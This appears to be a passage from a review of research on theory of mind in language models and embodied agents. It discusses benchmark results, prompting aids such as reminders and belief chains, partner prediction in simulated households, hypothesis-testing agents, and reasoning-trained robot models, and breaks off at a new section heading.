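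The scores for what the person knows are somewhat suspect, though, because every story is about someone who doesn't know something. The right answer to the first question is therefore always "no", and a model that tends to say "no" will score well without inferring what Mary knows. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. Gu and colleagues deliberately used only false beliefs, because a model could predict the behaviour of a well-informed Mary from the facts alone. Still, including some stories with well-informed characters would have exposed a bias towards "no".

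Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that matching people's answers doesn't show that a model computes them the same way. In their example, a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself.

The gap is also much smaller on some other benchmarks. Saxena and colleagues found gaps between −0.8 and 8.5 points on OpenToM, which has longer stories about several people. On DynToM, which follows people through five linked scenes, one of the three models they tested was better at the questions that required using mental states. But *DialToM* (2026) notes that another benchmark, RecToM, showed a large gap, as SimpleToM did.

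It's hard to tell whether newer models have closed the gap. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 49.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna and 67.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 891 SimpleToM questions, with all three question types pooled. The same version of GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% on those questions but only 24.4% in Gu and colleagues' test, so the choice of questions or the prompt must make a large difference to the scores.

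### Reminding a model of its own answer

If a model knows that Mary is unaware of the mould, the simplest remedy is to remind it. Gu and colleagues asked each model the first question, put the question and the model's own answer into the prompt, and then asked one of the others. They compared this reminder with two instructions. One told the model to think step by step. The other added that it should think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. The table gives the scores for predicting behaviour, followed by the scores for judging it:

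| Help | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.5% / 15.3% | 58.2% / 10.0% | 67.0% / 24.9% |
| Think step by step | 62.8% / 39.2% | 57.2% / 35.2% | 77.2% / 39.4% |
| Reminder | 82.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 25.8% | 96.9% / 84.1% |
| Think step by step about awareness | 87.4% / 86.7% | 87.5% / 79.9% | 92.7% / 77.8% |
| Reminder, and think about awareness | 93.5% / 94.7% | 94.9% / 90.7% | 96.9% / 96.5% |

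One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows why reasoning in general wasn't enough. Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour who can't see the snake sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that a snake is dangerous and that the neighbour would put safety first, keep away and call animal control. These steps are plausible but overlook the fact that the snake is hidden from the neighbour. GPT-4o's reasoning included this fact when the prompt mentioned awareness. MindPower reports a similar pattern with the same model, in which the belief-desire-intention chain helped and ordinary step-by-step reasoning barely did.

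The prompts that worked also contained a strong hint about what to look for. The answer in SimpleToM always depends on what somebody doesn't know, and these prompts included an instruction to think about awareness. In a kitchen, the important fact might instead be that someone can't reach the shelf or has changed their mind.

The hint to consider a mental state may matter more than the answer that comes with it. Chung and colleagues tested this with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and doesn't write text. Most of its improvement came from adding the related question about a mental state to its input. Adding a predicted answer as well had different effects on different tasks. If the same is true of language models, a BDI template might help mainly because its "belief" line prompts the model to consider a belief.

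### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction, or it may have what it needs but fail to use it. They tried to tell these explanations apart by giving three fairly small models different kinds of help and seeing which errors went away.

Besides the reminder, they tried putting one worked example in the prompt, a behaviour question with its right answer from the same broad type of situation. They also tried test-time training, which uses that example to adjust a small set of added weights. The model takes three training steps that make the right answer more probable, answers the new question, and then goes back to its original state. These are the SimpleToM scores, again for predicting behaviour and then for judging it:

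| Help | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.9% / 26.2% | 50.7% / 74.0% | 69.6% / 3.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% / 34.0% | 62.0% / 85.4% | 74.8% / 17.6% |
| Worked example | 66.0% / 14.0% | 60.5% / 45.4% | 73.4% / 26.8% |
| Test-time training | 37.1% / 26.4% | 55.0% / 74.5% | 71.4% / 5.3% |
| Reminder and test-time training | 69.7% / 33.7% | 66.4% / 86.4% | 77.3% / 18.7% |

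Llama correctly identified what the person knew 99.4% of the time, but without help its accuracy on behaviour was 70.5 points lower. The reminder closed about half of that gap. This is the study's best evidence for unused ability, because the reminder contains only a question and Llama's own answer to it, which add no new information about Mary.

Test-time training on top of the reminder brought Llama to 69.7%, but this is weaker evidence of what the model already knew. The training uses a correct answer, and in SimpleToM the correct prediction is always what an unaware person would do, so a model could learn to pick that option without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. The worked example has the same problem. Saxena and colleagues accept that recovery under these conditions doesn't prove the knowledge was there from the start.

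The worked example also made some judgements less accurate. It more than doubled Llama's score for predicting behaviour but cut its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%, a drop too large to be chance. Qwen's judgement score fell from 74.0% to 45.4%, which outweighed its gain in predicting behaviour. An example about what someone will do may teach a model how to predict behaviour while interfering with how it judges behaviour, but GPT-oss improved on both, so this can't be the full explanation. Llama's average over all three questions rose from 51.5% to 59.8%, so the average alone doesn't show that its judgement score fell.

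Some models still did poorly after being given help, which is evidence that they lacked the ability. GPT-oss never reached 50% on judgement. Even with an example from a different type of situation, it scored 42.2%. On DynToM, the models often couldn't use a correct record of mental states. When the researchers gave them a correct table of each person's belief, emotion, intention and action in every scene, overall accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss. Guessing scores about 14% on these questions.

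Saxena and colleagues leave the question open, since a different kind of help might have worked. For the larger models in Gu and colleagues' study, unused ability seems the better explanation, at least for stories this simple. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement score rose from 24.9% to 96.5% without the model being shown any correct answers.

The two studies report different scores without help for some models, which limits how precisely the gap can be measured. For Llama-3.1-8B, Gu and colleagues report 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% on the three questions without help. Their reminder lowered the judgement score to 27.2%, but the reminder in Saxena and colleagues' test raised it. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the two studies report judgement scores of 23.4% and 74.0% without help. Much of the difference may be because Gu and colleagues had the models write their choice, while Saxena and colleagues took the option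 to which the model gave the highest probability.

The scoring method also makes the study a poor test of chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers included an instruction to think step by step, which made little difference to most scores, but they apparently scored the options without letting the models write out any reasoning first.

### Whom would you help?

In *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose an action of their own, which is closer to a robot's problem. They adapted about 500 stories from ToMi, a benchmark based on the Sally and Anne test. In one story, Owen leaves and Nathan moves a suit from the cupboard to a basket. In ToMi, the model has to say where Owen will look for the suit. In the new version, Thinking for Doing, both men plan to use the suit soon, and the model has to say which character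 it would most want to help with information. The answer is Owen, but the question doesn't mention beliefs.

| | Where will he look? | Whom would you help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-L | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 15% |
| Guessing | 50% | 26% |

The drop is slightly exaggerated because the new question has more options. But on a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, GPT-4 still fell from 86% on the original question to 32% on the new one. People found the new question easy, with at least 17 of 20 raters agreeing on each story they saw and at least 19 agreeing on over 90% of the stories.

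Zhou and colleagues then gave the models hints to find out which step was failing. Telling them that the useful information was about an item's location, or telling them where Owen would look, helped a great deal. Spelling out background assumptions, such as that the cupboard and the basket are in the same room, made little difference. GPT-4 could evidently work out Owen's belief, since it had done so when asked, but it failed to pick that belief out from everything else it could have inferred from the story.

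A prompt called Foresee and Reflect raised GPT-4's score from 50% to 71%, while ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and two other general methods helped little. With this prompt, the model predicts what each character will probably do next and what difficulty they might meet, then considers whether anything it can do now would help. This is close to a BDI chain, but with predictions about future events in place of beliefs and desires. GPT-4 scored 53% without the prediction step and 60% without the reflection step, so both contributed.

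GPT-4 also did better with the new prompt when the stories had four possible containers instead of two, scoring 100% compared with 79% for chain-of-thought. But when the stories had two objects moving between two rooms, chain-of-thought did better, by 71% to 56%. The models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment's diagnosis is still useful, and Gu and colleagues' results with larger models support it.

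### Does more thinking help?

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer, had mixed results on SimpleToM when no special prompt pointed them to the relevant belief. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview did better than the other models, but o1 predicted behaviour correctly only 58.8% of the time, or 60.2% with a higher setting for reasoning effort.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and slightly worse on ToMATO, which is based on conversations. Results were mixed on Hi-ToM, the hardest of the three because of its nested beliefs. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on Hi-ToM at its lowest reasoning effort setting and 69.3% at its highest.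 Effort made almost no difference on the easier benchmarks.

Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is harmful on hard questions about mental states. Most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were very long, with lengths clustering around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Forcing a small Qwen model to answer after 1,500 tokens of reasoning raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%.

Many of the long wrong answers may be responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, because the researchers capped the output at 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters in English) where the model allowed it. Making the model answer after 1,500 tokens would prevent this. If the cap applied to o3, higher effort would make it run out of space more often. A rerun with a much higher cap would show whether the cap caused these errors. Until then, the study is weak evidence that thinking longer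 makes a model worse at understanding people.

Two of its other results are less exposed to this problem. Asking non-reasoning models to think step by step produced chains of moderate length and raised DeepSeek-V3's Hi-ToM score from 66.5% to 72.3%. At the deepest level of Hi-ToM, a Qwen model answered 49 questions correctly only with its reasoning mode on and 39 only with it off, so reasoning also made the model miss some questions it could otherwise answer. However, Hi-ToM's questions are mostly about what people believe, not what anyone should do about it.

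de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, give a more favourable account. Reasoning models coped better when the researchers changed the wording or details of standard psychological tests. The paper attributes this to finding the right solution more reliably, and not to a new way of reasoning about minds, which fits the idea that much of the ability is present but unused.

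### When a written belief is worth having

These results imply that writing down a belief before acting can help a robot whose model would have inferred the belief correctly but not used it. It can't help much if the model can't work out what follows from the belief, as happened with the correct tables on DynToM, and it can do harm if the belief is wrong. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 irrelevant predictions in the Foresee and Reflect format, such as that Sally would go to the bedroom to sleep, it scored 42%, compared with 50% with no special prompt.

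Chung and colleagues saw a larger effect with Jev. They attached a reason to each answer option and then swapped the reasons, so the argument for the right answer appeared next to a wrong one. On questions that Jev had previously answered correctly, its accuracy was 96.4% without reasons and 25.3% with swapped ones. With irrelevant neutral text instead of reasons, its accuracy was 96.8%, so the extra words didn't cause the drop.

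A designer can weigh the benefit against the harm. Let $c$ be the chance that the model writes a correct belief, $r$ its success rate after a correct one, $w$ its success rate after a wrong one, and $d$ its success rate with direct action prediction. Writing the belief is worthwhile if

$$c\,r + (1 - c)\,w > d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{d - w}{r - w}$$

Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time when it infers a belief correctly and 20% of the time when it infers one incorrectly. If it would succeed 50% of the time by acting directly, inferring beliefs first helps only if more than half of the inferences are correct. If it would succeed 75% of the time by acting directly, more than about 92% must be correct. A better direct predictor therefore has less to gain from inferring beliefs, and a level of accuracy that helps a weaker model may reduce a stronger model's success rate.

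Nobody has measured these four numbers on a robot. SimpleToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM consist of written stories, so the facts that matter are already picked out for the model. The model reads in the first sentence about Mary that the chips are mouldy, whereas a robot in a shop would have to discover this. The models also chose from short lists of answers and did not have to produce a plan that a simulator or robot arm could carry out.

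Some evidence from images also supports this. In the Director Task, a participant follows instructions from a "director" and has to ignore objects the director can't see when working out which object the director means. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLMs on this task. Without chain-of-thought, the models answered from their own viewpoint on 78% of trials, and reasoning improved several of them considerably. A household robot faces the same problem when a man asks for "the mug" and there are two, one of them in a cupboard that only the robot has seen inside.

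## Predicting a partner's next action is not the same as inferring a goal

A robot that shares the housework could write down a guess about what its partner will do next, instead of what the partner believes or wants. Like a written belief, the guess should help only if it is right often enough. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with pairs of simulated agents. When the agents had to predict each other's next action, they completed fewer tasks in almost every comparison.

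The experiment didn't involve hidden goals, so this isn't evidence against inferring them. One of its instructions is to put a candle and a candle holder on the white table in the living room, and to move a plant there too. Both agents receive the instruction, so each knows the other's goal, but not whether the other will go for the candle, go for the plant or search another room. If those three actions are equally likely, even an ideal predictor will be wrong two times in three. The next action can also be obvious when the goal isn't. Someone holding a plate in front of an open dishwasher will probably put it in, whether they are tidying up or just making room on the counter.

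### Two agents and a list of chores

The tasks come from *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark of 100,000 household tasks written in ordinary language. Szlatincsán and colleagues used 1,000 of them, set in 13 simulated houses. One agent plays a robot and the other plays a human. The same language model plans for each agent separately, and the agents can't talk to each other. Both can carry things, but only the human agent can clean, fill, pour, or switch things on and off. Both know the layout of the house but have to find the objects.

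The experiment turned three things on or off independently:

- **Partner's state:** while the agents are in the same room, each can read what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0".
- **Object locations:** while they are in the same room, they pool what they know about where objects are, with no record of who found or moved them.
- **Prediction:** before choosing its own action, each agent writes down the command it expects its partner to choose next.

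That makes eight conditions. With four language models as planners, there were 32 runs of 1,000 tasks, and limited computing resources meant only one run per combination. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks completed without prediction, then with it:

| What the agents could see or share | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
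| Neither | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Object locations | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Partner's state | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. Each success rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the smallest drops and the one gain could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain 15 drops out of 16, even given that the comparisons share tasks and models. Tasks also took longer with prediction in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

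The agents mentioned their partner much more often with prediction, at 55% to 100% of planning steps compared with 10% to 53% without it. Anyone who judged their teamwork by these mentions would have concluded that it had improved.

Seeing the partner's state was more useful. It reduced wasted effort, a measure of how often the agents moved things unnecessarily, for every planner. The figure fell from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek, from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini, and by three or four points for the Llama models. (Some of this may come from knowing more about objects, because an agent in this condition also received whatever its partner could currently see.)

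Sharing object locations mainly saved time, shortening tasks by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek. But it lowered the small Llama model's success rate by more than six points. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that this model couldn't tell when its partner was already dealing with a newly listed object.

### The plant that nobody moves

Szlatincsán and colleagues attribute the harm from prediction to premature commitment, in which an agent acts on what it expects its partner to do instead of on what it has seen. Suppose the robot finds the candle and the candle holder, and predicts that the human will fetch the plant. It puts its two objects on the table and declares itself finished. The human finishes too, having predicted that the robot would bring everything. The plant stays in the hallway, so the task fails. Like a helper that plans only for the most likely goal, the robot treated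 an uncertain guess as settled.

Consistent with this explanation, wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons when the agents had to predict, so they seem to have left more work to each other rather than collided more.

Another result suggests the same thing. When DeepSeek's agents shared nothing, the robot did 39% of its planning after the human had finished with prediction, compared with 20% without it. A robot that expects a finished partner to wash a cup will wait for help that isn't coming. But nobody counted how many chores went undone because an agent assumed its partner would do them, so premature commitment is still a hypothesis.

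The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. If the robot goes to check on the plant when the human already has it, the robot wastes a trip. If neither of them goes, they fail. A robot that is unsure what its partner will do should therefore usually check.

### Recognising an action that has already started

The agents replan at different times, so one is usually in the middle of an action when the other makes its prediction. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore scored the predictions in two ways. Suppose the human is carrying a cup to a table to put it down. Both "navigate to the table" and "place the cup on the table" count as correct under the lenient score, but only the second counts under the strict score, because it is the next action the human will choose.

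A robot that has just read "Walking in living_room_1" can earn the point under lenient scoring by restating what it read. This shows that the robot recognizes its partner's current action, not that it can anticipate the next one. Knowing the current action may help the robot avoid duplicating work, but it had that information before it wrote a prediction.

The difference matters a good deal for the results. These are the percentages of predictions in which the larger Llama model, playing the robot, named the right type of action, such as "navigate" or "place":

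| What the robot knew | Lenient score | Strict score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only what it had seen itself | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| Partner's state and shared object locations, when in the same room | 55.5% | 35.4% |
| Where every object was, at all times | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| Where every object was, and the partner's state, at all times | 65.6% | 43.5% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Seeing what the human was doing raised the lenient score by almost nine points but did not change the strict score. Judging by the lenient score alone, the robot would have seemed to get better at anticipating its partner.

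Even when it knew where everything was, the robot named the wrong type of action more than half the time. It named both the right type and the right objects only about 30% of the time. Szlatincsán and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to choosing among several plausible actions, as with the candle and the plant, so these errors don't show that the agents misunderstood each other.

### How far the result reaches

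The agents never had to say what their partner believed or wanted, so the result doesn't contradict the slight advantage that Mangalindan and colleagues saw from inferring a hidden goal in the La Boca study.

The experiment also didn't compare explicit reasoning with direct action prediction, because all the agents wrote a short thought before each action, with or without the prediction step. Even the ordinary prompt warned them that their partner might be doing part of the task. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of written reasoning, one of which included a guess about the partner.

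Turning prediction on also added a list of the partner's possible actions to the prompt. The limit of 250 tokens per planning step stayed the same, so a planner had to reason about two agents in the space it had previously used for one. A control with the longer prompt but no prediction would show how much this matters.

Giving the planner its partner's true next action would be even more useful. If success then rose, the problem would be bad predictions, whereas if it still fell, the planner would be misusing correct ones. There is some reason to expect a rise, because Szlatincsán and colleagues note that tests on the original benchmark found efficiency gains when one controller ran both agents and so knew what each would do.

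DeepSeek's results also suggest that bad guesses are the problem. As its agents could see and share more, the robot's lenient score rose from 27.9% to 49.0%, and the drop caused by prediction shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. Gemini's drop roughly halved once its agents could see each other's state. The larger Llama model's predictions also improved, but its drop grew from 3.1 points to 4.7. The drop became small only when the model was given every object's location (1.6 points, or 0.6 with the partner's state as well). Better information may make prediction nearly harmless for a capable planner, but no planner clearly benefited from prediction.

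Another possible cause is that both agents were predicting at once. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which two agents repeatedly choose A or B and score only if they choose differently. They got the maximum of 75 points when one agent predicted and the other reacted, but none when both predicted, because after each failure each agent expected the other to switch and so repeated its own choice. A simple cooking task took about 44 steps when one agent predicted and 96 when both did.

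But pairs in which neither agent predicted did just as badly. They scored no points in the game when they remembered only the last round, and they took the maximum 100 steps in the kitchen. Mutual prediction therefore can't by itself explain why the household agents did worse with prediction. Mu and colleagues also found that the problem was milder when there were more ways to coordinate, as there usually are with chores. Letting only one of the two household agents predict would be an easy way to test whether mutual prediction contributed.

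It's also unclear what would happen with a real robot and a real person. The simulator carried out every command without physical mistakes and gave the agents correct information about the objects they saw. The "human" was a language model that couldn't ask about the plant. A person might be harder to predict, but might also notice the plant in the hallway and bring it.

### Testing a hypothesis before relying on it

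Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, got much better results from a different kind of prediction. Their agent writes hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and keeps a score for each one. In the main test, two players walk around collecting resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors, then duel. After each duel, the agent does the following:

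1. It works out what the opponent played from its own choice and the reward it received.
2. It checks which hypotheses predicted that choice and updates their scores.
3. If no hypothesis has a high enough score, it writes a new one, with the best earlier ones in the prompt so that it can refine them.
4. It predicts the opponent's next choice and collects whatever beats it.

The reward $r$ for a hypothesis is 1 if it predicted correctly and −1 if it didn't. The score $V$ then moves 30% of the way towards the reward:

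$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Starting from zero, a hypothesis that keeps predicting correctly scores 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. The agent treats it as confirmed once the score reaches 0.7, which takes four correct predictions in a row. One wrong prediction then cuts the score from 0.76 to 0.23, and the agent goes back to considering alternatives. (Until a hypothesis passes the threshold, the agent acts on the latest one it has written.)

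Cross and colleagues compared this agent with PlanReAct, which has the same design but writes its plans without the module for hypotheses about other players. The comparison therefore works as an ablation. These are the average rewards over five episodes per type of opponent:

| Opponent | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always plays rock | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| Always plays paper | 59.6 | 13.0 |
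| Always plays scissors | 63.8 | 14.4 |
| Plays whatever beats the agent's last choice | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| Average over all nine types | 44.9 | 12.8 |

The module helped most against players with a fixed habit and made no clear difference against the one that adapted every round.

In one version of a finer ablation, GPT-4 still wrote a hypothesis and predicted from it, but didn't score or refine anything. It sometimes found the right strategy this way, but not reliably. Adding the scores improved the results, and both versions that combined them with explicit reasoning about the opponent averaged more than 10 against every type of opponent. Much of the benefit came from keeping good earlier hypotheses instead of only the latest one.

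The agent also did well in a cooperative kitchen, where two players make soup from opposite sides of a counter. With a skilled partner it scored 628, compared with 403 for PlanReAct. With a partner that never helped, it scored 427, compared with 293 for PlanReAct. These gains are harder to attribute to the agent's hypotheses about its partner because, for the kitchen only, Cross and colleagues added a module that checks whether the agent's last actions worked. Reflexion, which has such a module but no hypotheses about the partner, scored 398 with the unhelpful partner, so self-checking probably explains most of the gain in that case. Reflexion scored only 293 with the skilled partner, where the hypotheses seem to have mattered more.

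### Why prediction helped in one case and not the other

The household experiment and the duels differ in several ways at once:

| | Household chores | Rock, paper, scissors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent predicts | A single command, in a house full of objects | One of three choices, based on a hypothesis about strategy |
| How it finds out whether it was right | Only from what it happens to see | From the result of every duel |
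| What follows a wrong prediction | Nothing in particular | The hypothesis loses most of its score |
| The other player | The same model, which is also predicting | A program that follows a set policy |
| Their interests | Shared | Opposed |

The opposed interests probably explain a good part of the difference. In rock, paper, scissors, the best choice depends entirely on what the opponent does, so an agent that can predict its opponent has nearly all the information it needs. In the house, the plant has to reach the table whatever the partner does next. Predicting the partner can save a trip, but the agent can succeed without it.

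The duels also gave the agent a stable pattern to learn. If an opponent always plays rock, each round is further evidence of the same habit, and four correct predictions in a row are evidence that the agent has identified it. The household task ended once the agents had moved a handful of objects. A better household equivalent of a strategy would be "she washes and leaves the drying to me", which a robot could test over many meals. Szlatincsán and colleagues similarly recommend that real robots treat a prediction about a person as a hypothesis and confirm it by observation before acting on it.

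A more recent study gives some reason to doubt that written hypotheses help much when players cooperate. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, tested Hypothetical Minds in simulated kitchens with partners that preferred particular jobs. They compared it with ProAgent, a language-model planner that doesn't revise its beliefs about its partner during a task. Hypothetical Minds had a higher average reward than ProAgent in four of the nine settings and a lower average reward in four, and both scored zero in the remaining setting.

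Goel and colleagues' system uses inverse planning to estimate which job the partner is currently doing, such as chopping or plating. If the partner's actions don't fit the estimate, the agent interrupts its own job and makes a new plan. In the most open kitchen layout, ProAgent identified the partner's job about as accurately as their system did (78% against 79%). But it still chose or continued an unsuitable job at 41% of decisions there, compared with 20% for their system.

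The ablation separates two uses of the estimate. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the average rewards were:

| How the agent used its estimate of the partner's job | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Not at all | 1,080 |
| As information in the prompt | 1,190 |
| As a signal to stop and replan | 1,405 |
| Both | 1,533 |

Using the estimate as a signal beat putting it in the prompt in seven of the nine settings. Rewards varied a lot between episodes, with standard deviations above 400 in this kitchen, so the individual gaps are uncertain. In one setting, the agent that ignored its estimate did best.

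Still, including an estimate in the prompt usually did no harm here, unlike including the predictions in the household experiment. The estimate also differed from those predictions because it described what the partner was already doing and was right most of the time. A household robot built this way might expect the human to bring the plant, but go back for it after seeing the human walk past it.

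## Whether the steps must be written out

Goel and colleagues' kitchen agent gained more when its estimate of the partner's job could trigger a new plan than when the estimate only appeared in its prompt. An estimate can evidently help without being text that the model reads. So when researchers report that written reasoning improves a robot, they could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own experiment:

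| Claim | Experiment that would test it |
| --- | --- |
| Training on reasoning or mental-state labels helps | Train two models on the same demonstrations, only one of them with labels, and let neither write anything when it runs |
| Writing the steps at run time helps | Run one trained model with its writing switched on and then off |
| The written steps cause the action | Change the text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes to match |

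Any of these can be true without the others. Training on belief labels might teach a robot to notice who was in the room when the mug moved, and the robot might then fetch the mug equally well without writing out the steps. The written steps can also change what the robot does without improving it, if they are wrong too often.

### Embodied chain-of-thought

ECoT is the best-known vision-language-action model (VLA) that writes out its reasoning before acting. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues built it from OpenVLA in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). Before each action, the model restates the task, lists a plan, names the current subtask and gives a direction such as "move left". It then writes the position of its gripper in the image and the name and position of every object it detects.

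An object detector supplied the positions in the training labels, the robot's recorded motion supplied the directions, and Google's Gemini wrote the plans and subtasks. Labelling about 2.5 million steps took a week.

On a physical arm, with 314 trials per model, ECoT raised the success rate from 44% to 66% with a familiar camera angle and from 30% to 64% with a new one. A version that wrote only about subtasks, leaving out positions and directions, scored 48% with both. This is a little discouraging for BDI reasoning, because "she wants the mug" resembles a subtask more than it resembles a set of image coordinates. (The tasks were things like putting a mushroom in a pot, though, so there was nobody whose beliefs mattered.)

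The OpenVLA baseline was trained on the same demonstrations but not on the labels, and it did not write out any steps. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of training on the labels from the benefit of writing out the steps.

### Training on the reasoning, then leaving it out

Four of ECoT's authors helped to run the missing comparisons a year later. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained models on the same demonstrations and reasoning labels but used the labels in different ways. They tested them on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and took the most promising ones to a physical arm:

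| How the model trained | What it writes when it runs | LIBERO-90 | Physical arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions only | Nothing | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning and actions as separate examples, mixed together | Nothing | 69.3% | |
| Reasoning shown as input, but never as something to produce | Nothing | 70.3% | |
| Reasoning first, then actions | Nothing | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning followed by actions, with the reasoning missing from some examples | Nothing | 76.4% | 60.4% |
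| Full ECoT | Reasoning | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Actions, with 100 to 300 empty tokens before them | Empty tokens | 63.4% to 63.9% | |

The simulator results are precise, with 13,500 episodes per model, and they strongly support training on the labels. The model in the fifth row gained nine points without writing out the steps. In the cleanest version of the on-off test, Chen and colleagues had the same model write them out again, which made no real difference.

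Writing out the steps seems to matter more on the physical arm. Full ECoT beat the fifth-row model by 17 points, too large a gap to be chance with 111 trials each, although the two models were also trained differently. The model that didn't write out its steps tended to pick up the wrong object or hit obstacles, and writing out positions and directions would plausibly prevent both. Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 has so little variety that a model can memorise the reasoning.

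The model that learned reasoning first and actions second came within eight points of ECoT on the robot arm, a gap that could be due to chance. It achieved about 70% of ECoT's gain over the standard model without writing out its reasoning. Results varied by task. ECoT succeeded in two thirds of the trials that involved reaching for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, while this model succeeded in none. However, this model was better at putting a watermelon on a towel.

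In the last row, empty tokens lowered the score by almost four points. For this model, which has about a billion parameters, the content of the reasoning therefore mattered, not just the extra computation that writing allows. None of that content described mental states. IntentionVLA was trained on an analysis of what a person wanted, but its ablation was too small to be conclusive.

### Intention Distillation: a purpose the robot never writes

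*Act with Intent*, the source of the three-way comparison that MindPower lacked, describes a method called Intention Distillation. It trains a robot model to represent the purpose of its next movement internally:

1. A teacher VLM receives a short segment of a demonstration, including the instruction, a rough summary of the motion and a video of what happened. It works out what the segment was for.
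2. The researchers save numbers from one of the teacher's middle layers as a record of that interpretation.
3. The robot model sees only what a robot would have at the start of the segment (the image, the instruction and its joint positions). Halfway through its action network, it has to reproduce the teacher's numbers.
4. The remaining layers use the result to produce the movement. The teacher plays no part once training ends.

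If $I^*_k$ are the teacher's $K$ vectors and $\hat{I}_k$ are the robot's attempts to match them, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_I = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ 1 - \cos(\hat{I}_k, I^*_k) \right]$$

A network could learn to produce these vectors without using them. To prevent this, in about half of the training updates the later layers receive information about the image and instruction only through the recovered intent. Those updates also penalise the model if its predictions don't get worse when the intent is replaced with one from a different example.

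One ablation tested whether extra capacity could explain the gain. It added the same internal slots without the teacher's vectors to fill them and scored 57.0%, slightly worse than the action-only model. The model scored 76.0% when it predicted only the intent, and 85.5% when it also predicted the final image and a description of the purpose. Most of the total gain over the action-only model came from a single task, putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 30% to 100%. On the other three tasks, average success rose from 72% to about 81%, and nearly all of that increase came from predicting intent alone.

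On a physical robot, the full method raised average success from 62.0% to 68.7% across four tabletop tasks, each tested with familiar objects, new objects and clutter. The longest task, storing an object in a drawer, improved most. With familiar objects, the gap was already 20 points at the first grasp, so better tracking of the task's stages doesn't fully explain the improvement. The researchers didn't repeat the ablations on the physical robot, so the gain could come from intent or from the other training targets.

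They tested whether the internal representation drives the action. When they replaced the parts that identify the task with values from the same task, the simulated robot succeeded 84.5% of the time. It succeeded 45.2% of the time with values from a different task and 1.0% with random noise. Inserting values from a late stage made the robot try to put down an object it had never picked up. These edits also changed the predicted image and description, so the effect isn't due to intent alone. Still, this is stronger causal evidence than exists for most written reasoning. The method adds only about 5 milliseconds per decision.

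Nobody can read the vectors as a sentence, however.

### A belief vector that remembers the hidden object

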